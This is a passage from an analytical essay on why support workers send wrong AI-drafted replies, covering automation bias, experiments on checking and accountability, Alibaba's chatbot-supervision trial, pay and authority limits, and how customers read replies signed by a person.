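The software company's assistant learned from the company's best workers and continued to train on their chats. If those workers increasingly send what the assistant suggests, they will produce fewer new solutions for it to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions could then be worse at handling new problems, and they ask whether firms should pay workers for the data they provide.

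## Why people who read a wrong draft still send it

The three field studies could not show how many wrong drafts get past a reader. To find that out, an experimenter has to plant some. In the test closest to support work, 20 physicians reviewed drafted replies to patients, and each planted error got past at least 13 of them. The physicians were qualified in the field they were reading about, so lack of training is at best part of the explanation.

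### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Complacency is checking that output less, typically when other work competes for attention. In the shop whose draft wrongly tells a customer that she can return an opened item, one worker shows automation bias when he reads the clause that excludes opened items, assumes that the software applied an exception, and sends the draft. Another worker, with two more customers waiting, shows complacency when he sends it without opening the policy.

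It isn't a bias to rely on a tool that is usually right. Checking takes time, and a check is worth making only if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the draft is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss from a wrong reply and c is the cost of checking. Say a wrong answer about the opened item costs £40, a look at the policy reveals seven errors in ten, and the look takes a minute of the worker's time, worth 25p. If 2% of drafts are wrong, checking saves 56p on average and is worth doing. If 0.5% are wrong, it saves 14p and isn't. For a disputed payment of £2,000, the same check saves £7 even at the lower error rate. A worker whose trust is reasonable would skip the check on some drafts and insist on it for others, while a complacent worker skips it for the disputed payment too.

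Observers can't easily tell why someone who read a wrong draft still sent it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that someone who quickly accepts a plausible answer may be managing their time or may not care about the task. Novices may accept a wrong answer because they have no basis for judging it, regardless of how much they trust the software.

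Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of mistake people make when they rely on a machine. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it, as when the worker sends the false yes about the opened item. In an error of omission, a person doesn't do something necessary because the machine didn't prompt it, as when the dishwasher draft leaves out the need to register and the worker doesn't add it. Omissions should be harder to catch, because the draft contains no false sentence to notice.

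### Why rare errors get through

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it best from visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. Someone who rarely finds anything tends to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting something.

Dismissing a doubt about a draft can be logical. Suppose a worker has a vague feeling that a draft is off, and this feeling is eight times as likely with a wrong draft as with a right one. If one draft in five is wrong, the feeling raises the odds of an error from 1:4 to 8:4, or a 67% chance, and the worker will surely look into it. If one draft in 100 is wrong, the feeling raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, or about a 7% chance, so the worker has good reason to dismiss it.

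A better assistant therefore weakens the check on its own output. It may still leave customers better off. If 10% of 1,000 drafts are wrong and workers catch 60% of those, 40 wrong replies go out. If 1% are wrong and workers catch only 30%, 7 go out. But a firm that measured its workers' catch rate with the old assistant would now overestimate how much protection they provide.

These figures are invented, and the size of the effect for drafted replies is unknown. The physicians' study raises the same concern without testing it, suggesting in a passage quoted in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* that vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. Yet four of the 18 drafts (22%) had errors, and other experiments plant errors in 30%, half or all of the texts. If errors are rarer in a real support centre, workers there may well miss a larger share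 of them.

### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues published the physicians' study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician went through 18 fictitious patient messages, each with a machine-written draft reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts were wrong. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

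According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Seven to nine sent each wrong draft unchanged, and only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts on average.

At least 13 physicians missed each error, but at most nine sent the draft untouched, so at least four must have read the draft closely enough to edit it and still left the error in. Only five physicians noticed the hidden omission in the child's case, which was among the worst results, but at least 13 also missed the misspelled medicine, which was visible on the screen.

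Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. According to Medical Economics, the researchers' possible explanations for the misses include automation bias, workload, seeing what one expects to see, and not considering a second diagnosis once the first seems plausible. The study can't separate the effects of these factors. Since every physician saw drafts, it also can't show how many would have made the same mistakes when writing the replies themselves.

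Much of the study's set-up resembles a support desk, where the worker has a queue of written questions and a fluent draft for each, and most drafts are fine. The outdated vaccination advice is the same type of error as a draft that relies on last year's guarantee. But a physician can recognise a blood clot from memory, whereas a support worker often has to look up a clause and may have only seconds to decide, so support workers might catch fewer errors. They might also catch more, because many of their cases are simpler and the same few rules come up all day. The finding that applies best to support desks is that expertise and a chance to edit don't guarantee a real check. The two-thirds miss rate comes from only 20 people and four errors, so it can't be applied to support desks.

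Studies of real patient messages are more reassuring. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies and found that clinicians ignored most drafts, using between 12% and 36% in the pilots that reported usage. In one of these pilots, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. In another, physicians with drafts spent longer reading messages, and in example replies they kept the draft's pleasantries but changed the substance. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) likewise found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts.

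Taobao's workers also ignored most suggestions, but they usually sent the rest unedited. Clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Some of that difference must come from draft length, since a two-line suggestion needs less editing than a letter to a patient. Low use keeps some errors from patients, because a physician who ignores a wrong draft can't pass it on. But we can't tell from it how many errors remain in the drafts physicians use, and the live studies had no planted errors to count.

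### Six experiments on accountability for checking

Le and Kunz (2026) propose in *When humans stop thinking* that people check less when they don't expect to have to justify what they approved. They tested this in six online experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 people who worked in retail. Each participant played an employee, read the correct facts and then reviewed machine-written text that got at least one of them wrong. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, show the result to a manager and justify their decisions. The others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the text.

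| Task | Planted error | What else varied |
|---|---|---|
| Four social media posts for a clothes shop | One post said the shop never closed, another promised free shipping on every order | Nothing |
| Summary of customer reviews (the 160 retail workers) | Praise for colour options that no review mentioned | Nothing |
| Email for a car dealer | An online-only offer extended to the showroom | Nothing |
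| Refund request at an electronics shop | The missing charger left out | Complexity and workload |
| Appointment schedule at a clinic | The doctor's requested break left out | Shared or independent work |
| Warranty letter about a television | The fault blamed on the customer's power supply, although the technical report pointed to a possible defect | Accountability for outcome or procedure |

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on complacency. In the first three, Le and Kunz also analysed whether participants accepted the text. Those with higher complacency scores were more likely to accept wrong text, but no more likely to accept the two correct posts for the clothes shop. This suggests that the score reflects poor checking and not just a general readiness to approve.

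Among the retail workers, years in the trade had no significant link with complacency or with accepting the false summary. Those who felt more ready to use AI were more likely to accept the summary, and the odds roughly doubled with each point on the readiness scale.

The refund task is the closest to ordinary support work. Participants played a customer service representative at a shop called TechMart Electronics. They read that a customer wanted a refund and had reported a missing charger. The machine-written report didn't mention the missing charger, and participants had to accept or reject the report before it went to the finance department. Le and Kunz varied the task's complexity by describing the five-step refund procedure either briefly or in great detail. They varied the workload by telling participants they had either several other urgent tasks or only a few requests and no deadlines.

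When the task was complex and the workload high, each one-point drop in felt accountability went with a 0.37-point rise in complacency (95% interval 0.15 to 0.59). In the other three combinations of complexity and workload, the estimates ranged from about zero to 0.14, and none was statistically significant. High complexity or high workload alone therefore did little to strengthen the link. The evidence that the combination matters needs repeating, though, because the intervals overlap and the three-way interaction only just reached significance with about 280 people.

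In the clinic experiment, complacent participants were less willing to oversee the machine's output when they read that their work was closely tied to a team's. When they worked alone, complacency made no significant difference to their willingness. Le and Kunz explain this as diffusion of responsibility, where everyone assumes someone else will catch the mistake. However, the team members also read that an error could disrupt everyone's work, while the people working alone read that an error would have little effect. If anything, the higher stakes should have made the team members more careful, so the result is still a problem for firms that rely on a colleague to catch mistakes later.

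In the warranty experiment, some participants read that the firm would judge them on whether they had followed its review procedure, whatever the result. Others read that it would judge them on the result, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests. Among those judged on procedure, more complacent participants tended to trust the wrong letter more (0.43, interval 0.12 to 0.74). A worker judged this way can tick "reviewed" and feel that the job is done. Among those judged on results, there was no clear link between complacency and trust in the letter (−0.09, interval −0.39 to 0.21).

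In a blog article on the research, Kunz and Le conclude that firms which hold employees accountable for outcomes tend to reduce the risk of errors. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that complacency no longer predicted trust in the letter when people were accountable for results. The published analysis doesn't show that accountability made people trust the wrong letter less overall. In a real support centre, the outcome may also be a satisfaction score, which a pleasant wrong answer can raise.

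### How much of this is behaviour

The main weakness of the six experiments is their heavy reliance on questionnaires. Complacency and accountability are both scores based on what participants said about themselves. Le and Kunz randomly assigned people to the two sets of instructions, but their regressions appear to use each person's rating of how accountable they felt. The random assignment therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions.

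The effect of accountability on sending wrong text is also indirect. Lower accountability is linked to more complacency, which is linked to accepting wrong text. Once the analysis includes complacency, accountability has no significant direct effect on whether people accept any of the wrong texts. For the false opening hours, the first link is 0.30 and the second is 0.56. Their product is about 0.17, close to the reported indirect effect of 0.16 in log-odds. Each one-point drop in felt accountability would therefore raise a 50% chance of accepting the post to about 54%.

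The instructions changed felt accountability by less than half a point in that experiment. It averaged 6.07 among people who had to answer to a manager and 5.63 among the others, so the implied change in acceptance is about two percentage points. The instructions had a much larger effect in the car dealer experiment, where the averages were 6.32 and 3.56, and a similar calculation gives about seven percentage points. Both estimates assume that the links are causal and that half the people would otherwise accept the text. The article doesn't report what percentage of participants accepted each wrong text, so readers can't compare the two groups directly or compare the results with the physicians' miss rate.

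Felt accountability and the other measured factors explained between 4% and 16% of the variation in complacency, so most of it had other causes. Le and Kunz also try to distinguish complacency from overreliance, meaning a belief that the software's judgment is better than one's own. In the car dealer experiment, low accountability was linked to complacency but not to overreliance. However, the interval for the difference between the two indirect effects (−0.003 to 0.21) just includes zero. In the refund experiment, overreliance predicted complacency more strongly than accountability did.

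The workload was fictional as well. Participants read that they were busy, but they had no other customers to answer. Le and Kunz acknowledge that people playing a role may not behave like employees, and they call for studies in working firms. Such studies would help, since in the Alibaba trial the workers' survey answers about busy times didn't match the logs.

### Time pressure, rewards and the effort of correcting

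Other experiments measured what people did when the machine was wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. These participants consulted it more than half the time. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. They also became more confident, even when they had accepted its wrong answers.

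Shaw and Nave then added time pressure in a second experiment, and payment for correct answers with immediate feedback in a third. Correct chatbot answers made up for some of the harm from time pressure. People were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, with or without time pressure or payment. According to Ars Technica, as quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, people accepted 73.2% of faulty answers overall and overruled 19.7%.

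Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, where people adopt the machine's answer instead of working out their own. The term is a little unfair to the participants, who had no warning that the chatbot was rigged and knew from experience that chatbots usually get such puzzles right. By the formula above, their trust may have been reasonable, but it left them unable to notice when the chatbot went from right to wrong. A support worker has the same difficulty when an assistant that answers questions about opening hours well gets a question about guarantees wrong.

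*PaperTrail* (2026) tested software that links each claim in a machine-written answer to evidence in scholarly papers. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and more than half named lack of time as an obstacle to using the links or checking the sources. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." A support worker in a live chat is likely to use citations even less.

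When no article covers a customer's question, such as the one about the damaged floor under the dishwasher, the worker's right answer is often "I don't know, let me find out". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated such answers, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up a correct answer that they knew or could have reached. When accuracy was rewarded, people consulted the advice less and admitted ignorance somewhat more often, but they still tended strongly to follow the advice.

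Rewards did even less in a larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. But when people who flagged a wrong figure also had to enter the right one, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Taobao's one-click sending likewise makes accepting a draft less work than correcting it.

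### When people do catch errors

Beck and colleagues surveyed the participants' attitudes a week before the task, and these predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic facts. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. But the study doesn't show that making someone more sceptical improves their checking, because people who were already sceptical may differ in other ways.

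Knowledge of the subject helps, but only somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When shown a wrong suggestion without an explanation, the tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. The two groups did about equally well without suggestions, so the tutors' experience made them harder to mislead. But people without suggestions made fewer wrong decisions on the same questions, so the tutors would still have done better on them without the AI.

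In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people had some ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, since they followed the correct ones more often. They were best at this when they saw the prediction alone. Adding an explanation written by a language model made them follow more predictions, but much of the increase came from wrong ones, and their accuracy hardly changed. A support worker who reads an explanation may still have nothing to check it against.

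How well workers spot a wrong draft depends heavily on what they can check it against. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged machine answers, 70% of which were correct. One group had the full source document, another had automatically selected passages, and a third had supporting information from a language model. The third group was much worse at spotting wrong answers than the other two. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers. The worker with the dishwasher draft has a similar choice between opening the guarantee article and asking the assistant whether its answer is right.

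## Time, pay and authority in support work

A worker can check the dishwasher draft by opening the guarantee article, but other customers wait while he reads it. His employer sets his targets, the pay rules and the number of chats he handles at once, which determine how much time he has to check. It also decides what he may do if he finds a mistake.

### A time budget for one chat

Alibaba's published averages are detailed enough for a rough time budget. In the data from Ni and colleagues, a chat lasted 466 seconds and a worker had 2.7 chats open when a new one began. If workers are always this busy and divide their attention evenly, each chat gets

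465.62 / 2.68 ≈ 174 seconds

of a worker's own time, and the worker finishes about 21 chats an hour.

| Use of the worker's time | Seconds per chat | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 174 | Alibaba's averages |
| Typing | 105 | Alibaba's average |
| Reading the customer's 11 messages | 45 | Assumes 4 seconds each |
| Left for everything else | 24 | The remainder |
| Opening the order and finding the purchase date | 10 | Assumption |
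| Opening the policy and finding the clause | 30 | Assumption |

The full check takes 40 seconds, but the worker has 24. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, because the study has no timings for opening a policy or an order. A worker who knows the clause by heart needs to open only the order, and has time to do so. If each message takes two seconds to read instead of four, the worker has time for the full check, but only about six seconds remain for everything else, such as asking a seller to approve a refund.

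Workers have the least time at the start of a chat, the only stage when Taobao's assistant offers drafts. They took 36 seconds to identify the problem, or about 13 seconds of attention if they split it evenly among their chats. A worker who wants to spend 40 seconds checking a draft has to keep the customer waiting for a first proper answer.

Handling several chats at once also uses up pauses in which a worker could check. Taobao's customers took a total of 261 seconds per chat to reply to messages. A worker with one customer could read the policy during those pauses without delaying anyone, but a worker with two or three customers uses them to help the others.

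Making time for checks need not reduce output much. If workers added the 40-second check to every chat, they would finish about 17 chats an hour instead of 21. If they did so only when they used a draft, as they did in 21.5% of chats, they would finish about one fewer an hour. Limiting workers to one chat at a time would reduce output far more, to about 13 an hour even if each chat took only the 285 seconds during which they were active in it.

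### Who pays for the extra seconds

When a firm pays by the chat, workers can earn less if they take time to check. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a second experiment at Alibaba, describes Taobao's workers as remote gig workers. Their base pay was proportional to the number of chats they resolved in a shift, and Alibaba multiplied it by a bonus coefficient for quality.

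Under the time budget above, a worker who adds 40 seconds to each chat resolves 19% fewer chats per hour. The bonus coefficient would have to rise by 23% to offset this. For a worker who checks only the drafts he uses, a rise of about 5% would be enough. Even then, he gains only if the quality score reflects whether the answer was right, which a customer's rating may not do.

Staff on a fixed wage face a similar choice when managers set targets for handle time, the time a worker spends on one customer contact. The extra 40 seconds appear in that day's figures, but no record shows that they prevented a complaint.

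Faster drafting can make these targets harder to meet if managers forget that someone still has to read the drafts. Tate and Yang describe this problem in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, which covers organisations that use AI to write reports and proposals. The writer used to do about 80% of the work and the expert reviewer the rest, but now the shares have roughly reversed. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes have to "let it go". This account draws on an industry panel, not on measurements. A two-line reply also takes far less time to review than a 50-page report, but support workers, like these reviewers, have to check a lot of text that software produces in seconds.

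### Workers who supervise a chatbot

In the second Alibaba experiment, a chatbot that Alibaba developed in May 2024 answered customers itself while a worker supervised. It identified the customer's problem, asked follow-up questions and proposed a remedy from the platform's standard procedures. It handled only chats about routine issues that the platform had classed as suitable, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data.

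Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them supervised the chatbot in routine chats and handled all their other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without it. Workers supervising the chatbot could watch it on a separate screen and take over at any time. Because they couldn't watch everything, one program scanned the customer's messages for signs of frustration and another for requests beyond the chatbot's abilities. Either program could hand the chat to the worker, who then had to finish it.

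Wang and colleagues compared the groups' results with those from the two weeks before the launch. The chatbot shortened routine chats by about 15% and lowered their ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The estimated share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points.

The chatbot may well have left more problems unsolved. The researchers conclude that it had little effect on repeat contacts, because the rise they measured wasn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 5.2 points, and a similar rise of 2.5 points was significant when they analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

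These losses do not show in the averages for all chats, because routine chats were few and supervisors' ratings rose slightly in the rest. Overall, chats became about 3% shorter, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

### Technical failures and frustrated customers

Workers took over about two-thirds of the supervised chats. To see when this helped, Wang and colleagues matched each supervised chat with a similar one handled by a worker without the chatbot. They matched chats on problem type, how upset and urgent the customer's first message was, and the customer's and worker's histories.

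| What happened in the supervised chat | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program handed over a request that the chatbot couldn't handle | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| A program handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
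| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.86 |

The last row shows a 48% fall in duration. The published text gives the fall as 64.6%, but that figure is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. The table converts all such coefficients for duration to percentage changes.

Workers coped well with technical failures, although the chats took longer. In a sample chat, a customer had paid 653 and received a refund of only 598. The chatbot replied that, "after verification", there was no problem with the refund. The worker who took over found a service fee missing from the refund request and returned the rest of the money.

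Frustrated customers were harder to help. The program usually detected their frustration late in the chat, after several useless exchanges. Workers then sent them 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten in the other chats they took over. The workers also made less effort to find out what was wrong, offered less useful solutions and were less likely to explain or follow up without being asked. Workers' empathy scores were about the same.

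Wang and colleagues attribute the reduced effort to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will help. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to reverse a bad experience. Workers who stepped in unprompted did so earlier, put in more effort and lost fewer rating points.

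Some of the difference in ratings comes from how the researchers grouped the chats. They matched chats that began alike, but a chat entered the frustrated group only because the customer later showed frustration or doubt. Many of the matched chats probably never went wrong, so they would have had better ratings even if every rescue had been perfect. The 0.93-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much an earlier or more energetic rescue would recover. The evidence of reduced effort is also modest, since the difference is about one message in ten and a worker who takes over late may have fewer questions left to ask. The grouping doesn't affect the overall fall of 0.41 points, which comes from the random assignment.

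Weighting the changes in the table by the number of rated chats suggests that about 60% of that fall came from chats that nobody took over, and about 25% from the frustrated group. Customers in the chats that nobody took over were no more likely to come back, and neither program had raised an alarm. Wang and colleagues suspect that these customers disliked how the chatbot communicated. A human in the loop who steps in only when something goes wrong can't do much about that.

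### How Alibaba paid supervisors

Supervisors had little financial reason to step in. Alibaba paid for routine chats by volume, whether the chatbot or a person had done the work, while pay for other chats also depended on quality. A supervisor who took over a routine chat earned no more for it than one who left it to the chatbot, and could have spent that time on another customer and perhaps earned a larger bonus.

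The experiment can't show whether the pay rule affected workers' behaviour, because Alibaba didn't vary it. The rule also appears to have covered routine chats that workers handled without the chatbot. It was the same for technical failures and frustrated customers, so it can't by itself explain why workers tried less hard with the frustrated customers. But it may have made taking over a difficult chat even less attractive, since the worker put in more effort for the same fee.

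Pay might also help explain why supervisors' ratings rose by 0.09 points in their other chats. In those chats, they switched to other customers less often and spent six seconds less away from the conversation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot taking over part of the workload and freeing up attention. But the chatbot finished fewer than 4,000 chats alone, or about 13 per supervisor over the 17 days, which can't have freed up much. Supervisors may also have given more attention to the chats in which quality affected their pay. The study can't separate these explanations.

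Alibaba could instead assign supervision to specialists, who might notice frustration sooner. Wang and colleagues warn that specialists could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and that constant contact with angry people could exhaust them. Lu asks who would want such a job, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for those who do it.

### When the worker sees the error but can't correct it

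Workers may also have tried less hard with frustrated customers because they had nothing better to offer. Alibaba's standard procedures applied whether the chatbot or a worker finished the chat. If the procedures rule out a refund, a customer angry with the chatbot for refusing one will hear the same refusal from a worker.

The dishwasher case shows how a worker can find an error and still be unable to stop it. The draft says that the customer must pay for the repair because the guarantee lasts one year. The worker remembers an announcement that it now lasts two. But his script comes from the old article, and the firm's monitoring software marks him down if he departs from it. He can waive charges as an exception, but only up to £50, and the repair costs £120. The product team that owns the article accepts corrections only through a form and takes a week to reply. His supervisor could approve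 the repair but is dealing with another complaint, and two other customers are waiting, so the worker sends the draft.

He didn't relay the answer, because he tested it and knew that it was wrong. But the review was still only a nominal check, since it couldn't stop the error. The chance that a worker corrects a wrong draft is

P(looks) × P(recognises the error | looks) × P(can correct it | recognises it).

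Training alone may achieve little in a firm that gives its workers little authority to correct errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that workers look closely at 60% of wrong drafts, recognise the error in 70% of those and have the authority to correct half of the errors they recognise. They then correct 21% of all wrong drafts. Training that raised recognition to 90% would increase this to 27%, while full authority would increase it to 42%.

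Firms have good reasons to limit support workers' authority. A cap on refunds reduces fraud and favouritism, and limits the damage when a worker is confidently wrong about a policy. Scripts help a firm treat customers alike. But these reasons don't justify making a worker send an answer he knows is wrong.

Workers' limited authority may be why Taobao's drafting assistant didn't reduce repeat contacts, but the trial didn't test the effect of giving them more.

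### What workers say about scripts and monitoring

Some call-centre workers report a worse version of this problem, in which they risk punishment for following the software. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, a 2023 statement to the US Senate, Salaam passed on complaints from members of the Communications Workers of America, a union. The members said that software enforced scripts that often recommended wrong solutions, some of which violated company policy.

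The statement also cites a survey of nearly 3,000 of the union's call-centre members, conducted with Cornell and McMaster universities. Most respondents said that automated feedback had made their work more stressful. But workers whose tools helped them find product and customer information were more satisfied with their jobs, so the survey doesn't support a general case against AI assistance. Communications Workers of America's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing* reports that the union still relied on these results in later testimony to Congress. The results come from a union with an interest in the subject and describe the tools of 2023.

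Software that suggests a reply may also monitor the worker. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) describes assistants that track the tone, emotion and content of calls and tell workers in real time what to say. A worker who disagrees with a suggestion has to consider how that will look to a manager.

The effect depends partly on what managers do with the records. According to Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, workers whose employers used automated feedback only for coaching could put it in context and follow it where it made sense. When employers used it in performance reviews, that context was often missing. *Making Call Center Jobs Better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020), an older call-centre survey, likewise suggests that workers are less stressed when they have more control over how they talk to customers and when managers use monitoring to develop their skills rather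 than discipline them.

According to the DeGroote School of Business, some unions have negotiated agreements that restrict the use of performance data for discipline, including one that forbids managers to track calls through keyword searches. Salaam says her union's contracts also guarantee time between calls for complex problems and paperwork, which gives workers some of the time they need for a check.

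In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), 13 call-centre workers said their AI assistant spared them from remembering addresses and customer details, and they liked it overall. But it also created work. It misrecognised some of what callers said, so they had to check its output by hand, and its text often didn't follow the company's procedures. They found redundant or wrong suggestions most frustrating when they were busy.

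The Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 South Korean call-centre workers between September and November 2025 (Lee, 2026, *S. Korea*). About 63% had dealt with complaints about AI, and 61% said that their working conditions had got worse. Average daily complaints rose from 8.55 before AI was introduced to 10.08 afterwards. Only 1.5% of the workers said that management had consulted them or their representatives about its introduction.

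The Korean sample is small, and the rise in complaints may have other causes. But the survey supports the finding from Alibaba that workers often have to deal with customers already annoyed by a machine. None of these surveys and interviews measured how often workers who believe a draft is wrong send it anyway because they fear the consequences of changing it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to the failure protects the system by absorbing the blame.

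A support worker fits this description only if he both lacks control and gets the blame. The workers in Salaam's statement fit it best. If software enforces a script and a manager disciplines the worker for giving the script's wrong answer, the worker gets the blame for the firm's mistake. But the statement has no figures on how often this happens and doesn't include the employers' side.

The Commonwealth Bank employee who passed on the wrong phone number fits this pattern less well. The bank shares responsibility for the lack of training, but the employee chose the tool and could have checked the number. A worker whose software enforces a script has much less control.

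The workers in the Korean survey had to face customers' anger about systems that almost none of the workers had a say in. This is close to Elish's idea, but an angry caller doesn't necessarily hold the worker responsible, and it's unclear from the published summary whether employers did. Whether the firm must compensate a customer is a separate legal question.

Alibaba's chatbot supervisors had limited control, since they couldn't watch every chat and the program often transferred frustrated customers to them too late. The bonus rule didn't apply to these chats, so the chatbot's poor ratings shouldn't have reduced the supervisors' pay directly, but they also earned nothing extra for a good rescue. Alibaba could have kept these chats exempt from the bonus rule and still rewarded good rescues by paying extra for the time a worker spent on a chat after taking over.

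## What customers take a human reply to mean

The customer with the leaking dishwasher doesn't know about the worker's targets, his £50 limit or the draft on his screen. She gets a reply signed "Henry" saying the guarantee lasts one year and the repair will cost £120. Whether she pays, argues or reads the guarantee herself depends partly on what she thinks Henry did before replying.

### What a name suggests

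The customer may reasonably assume that Henry read her messages and understood that the machine is 20 months old. She may also assume that he looked up the guarantee, that he could have made an exception if her case deserved one, and that he or the firm will take responsibility for the reply if it is wrong.

If Henry relayed the draft, he didn't check the guarantee. He may still have understood the case, especially if he had asked the customer several questions himself. But if he started from a machine-written summary and clicked on the first suggestion, he may not even know how old the dishwasher is. The customer can't tell which of these happened.

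Henry couldn't have waived the £120 charge even if he had written the reply himself, but a relayed refusal can still mislead the customer. She may think that someone weighed her case before deciding "I'm afraid you'll have to pay", and so not ask for an exception that nobody has considered.

Customers are closer to right when they assume that someone will be accountable for the reply. Henry is a real person, the firm can trace the reply to him, and the customer can give his name when she complains. However, a different worker may handle her next contact.

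Patients seem to make similar assumptions about medical staff. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, their trust in the tools depended on the expertise and accountability of the professionals who used them.

Customers also write differently when they think a person may be reading. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with a customer-service chatbot backed by employees. When the firm disclosed that employees were involved, customers wrote in a style closer to the one they would use with a person, apparently to make a good impression. The chatbot could then handle fewer requests by itself, so the employees had more work.

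### The same message under different labels

Researchers test how much the supposed author matters by showing people identical text and changing only the label. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, did this with 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The panel read invented patient messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. The replies came either from physicians or from GPT-3.5, whose text physicians had reviewed and barely changed. Each reply had a label naming a human or AI as the author, or no label.

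People preferred the AI-written replies, rating them 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, whether a person or AI had written the reply. Unlabelled replies did about as well as those labelled human, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human author unless told otherwise. The answers date from late 2023, so patients may be quicker to suspect AI now.

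*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found the same pattern. Average trust was highest for machine-written text labelled human (3.92), followed by machine-written text labelled AI (3.78), human-written text labelled human (3.67) and human-written text labelled AI (3.56). A relayed draft is also machine-written text under a human name, so customers may trust it more both because of how the machine writes and because they think a person wrote it.

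Machine text may score well partly because it is longer and more detailed, as Cavalier and colleagues observed of their replies. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) points out that material added by AI can make a post seem more credible even if nobody has verified it, because readers can't tell where it came from. The invented rule about paying up to £200 for a damaged floor would probably have the same effect, because a precise sum makes it look as though Henry found the policy.

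Firms also have a commercial reason not to mention the software. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, whether or not people already suspected it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians on five-point scales. Even physicians who used AI only for administration scored 3.66 for trustworthiness, against 3.88 when the description didn't mention AI. People were also less willing to make an appointment with the physicians who used AI.

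Labelling only some messages may also mislead customers about the rest. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the possibility that labels make readers trust unlabelled false text more, because they assume a person wrote it. If the dishwasher maker labels its chatbot but not the drafts that Henry sends, the customer has even more reason to think that Henry wrote his answer himself.

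### Labels that mention a person and a machine

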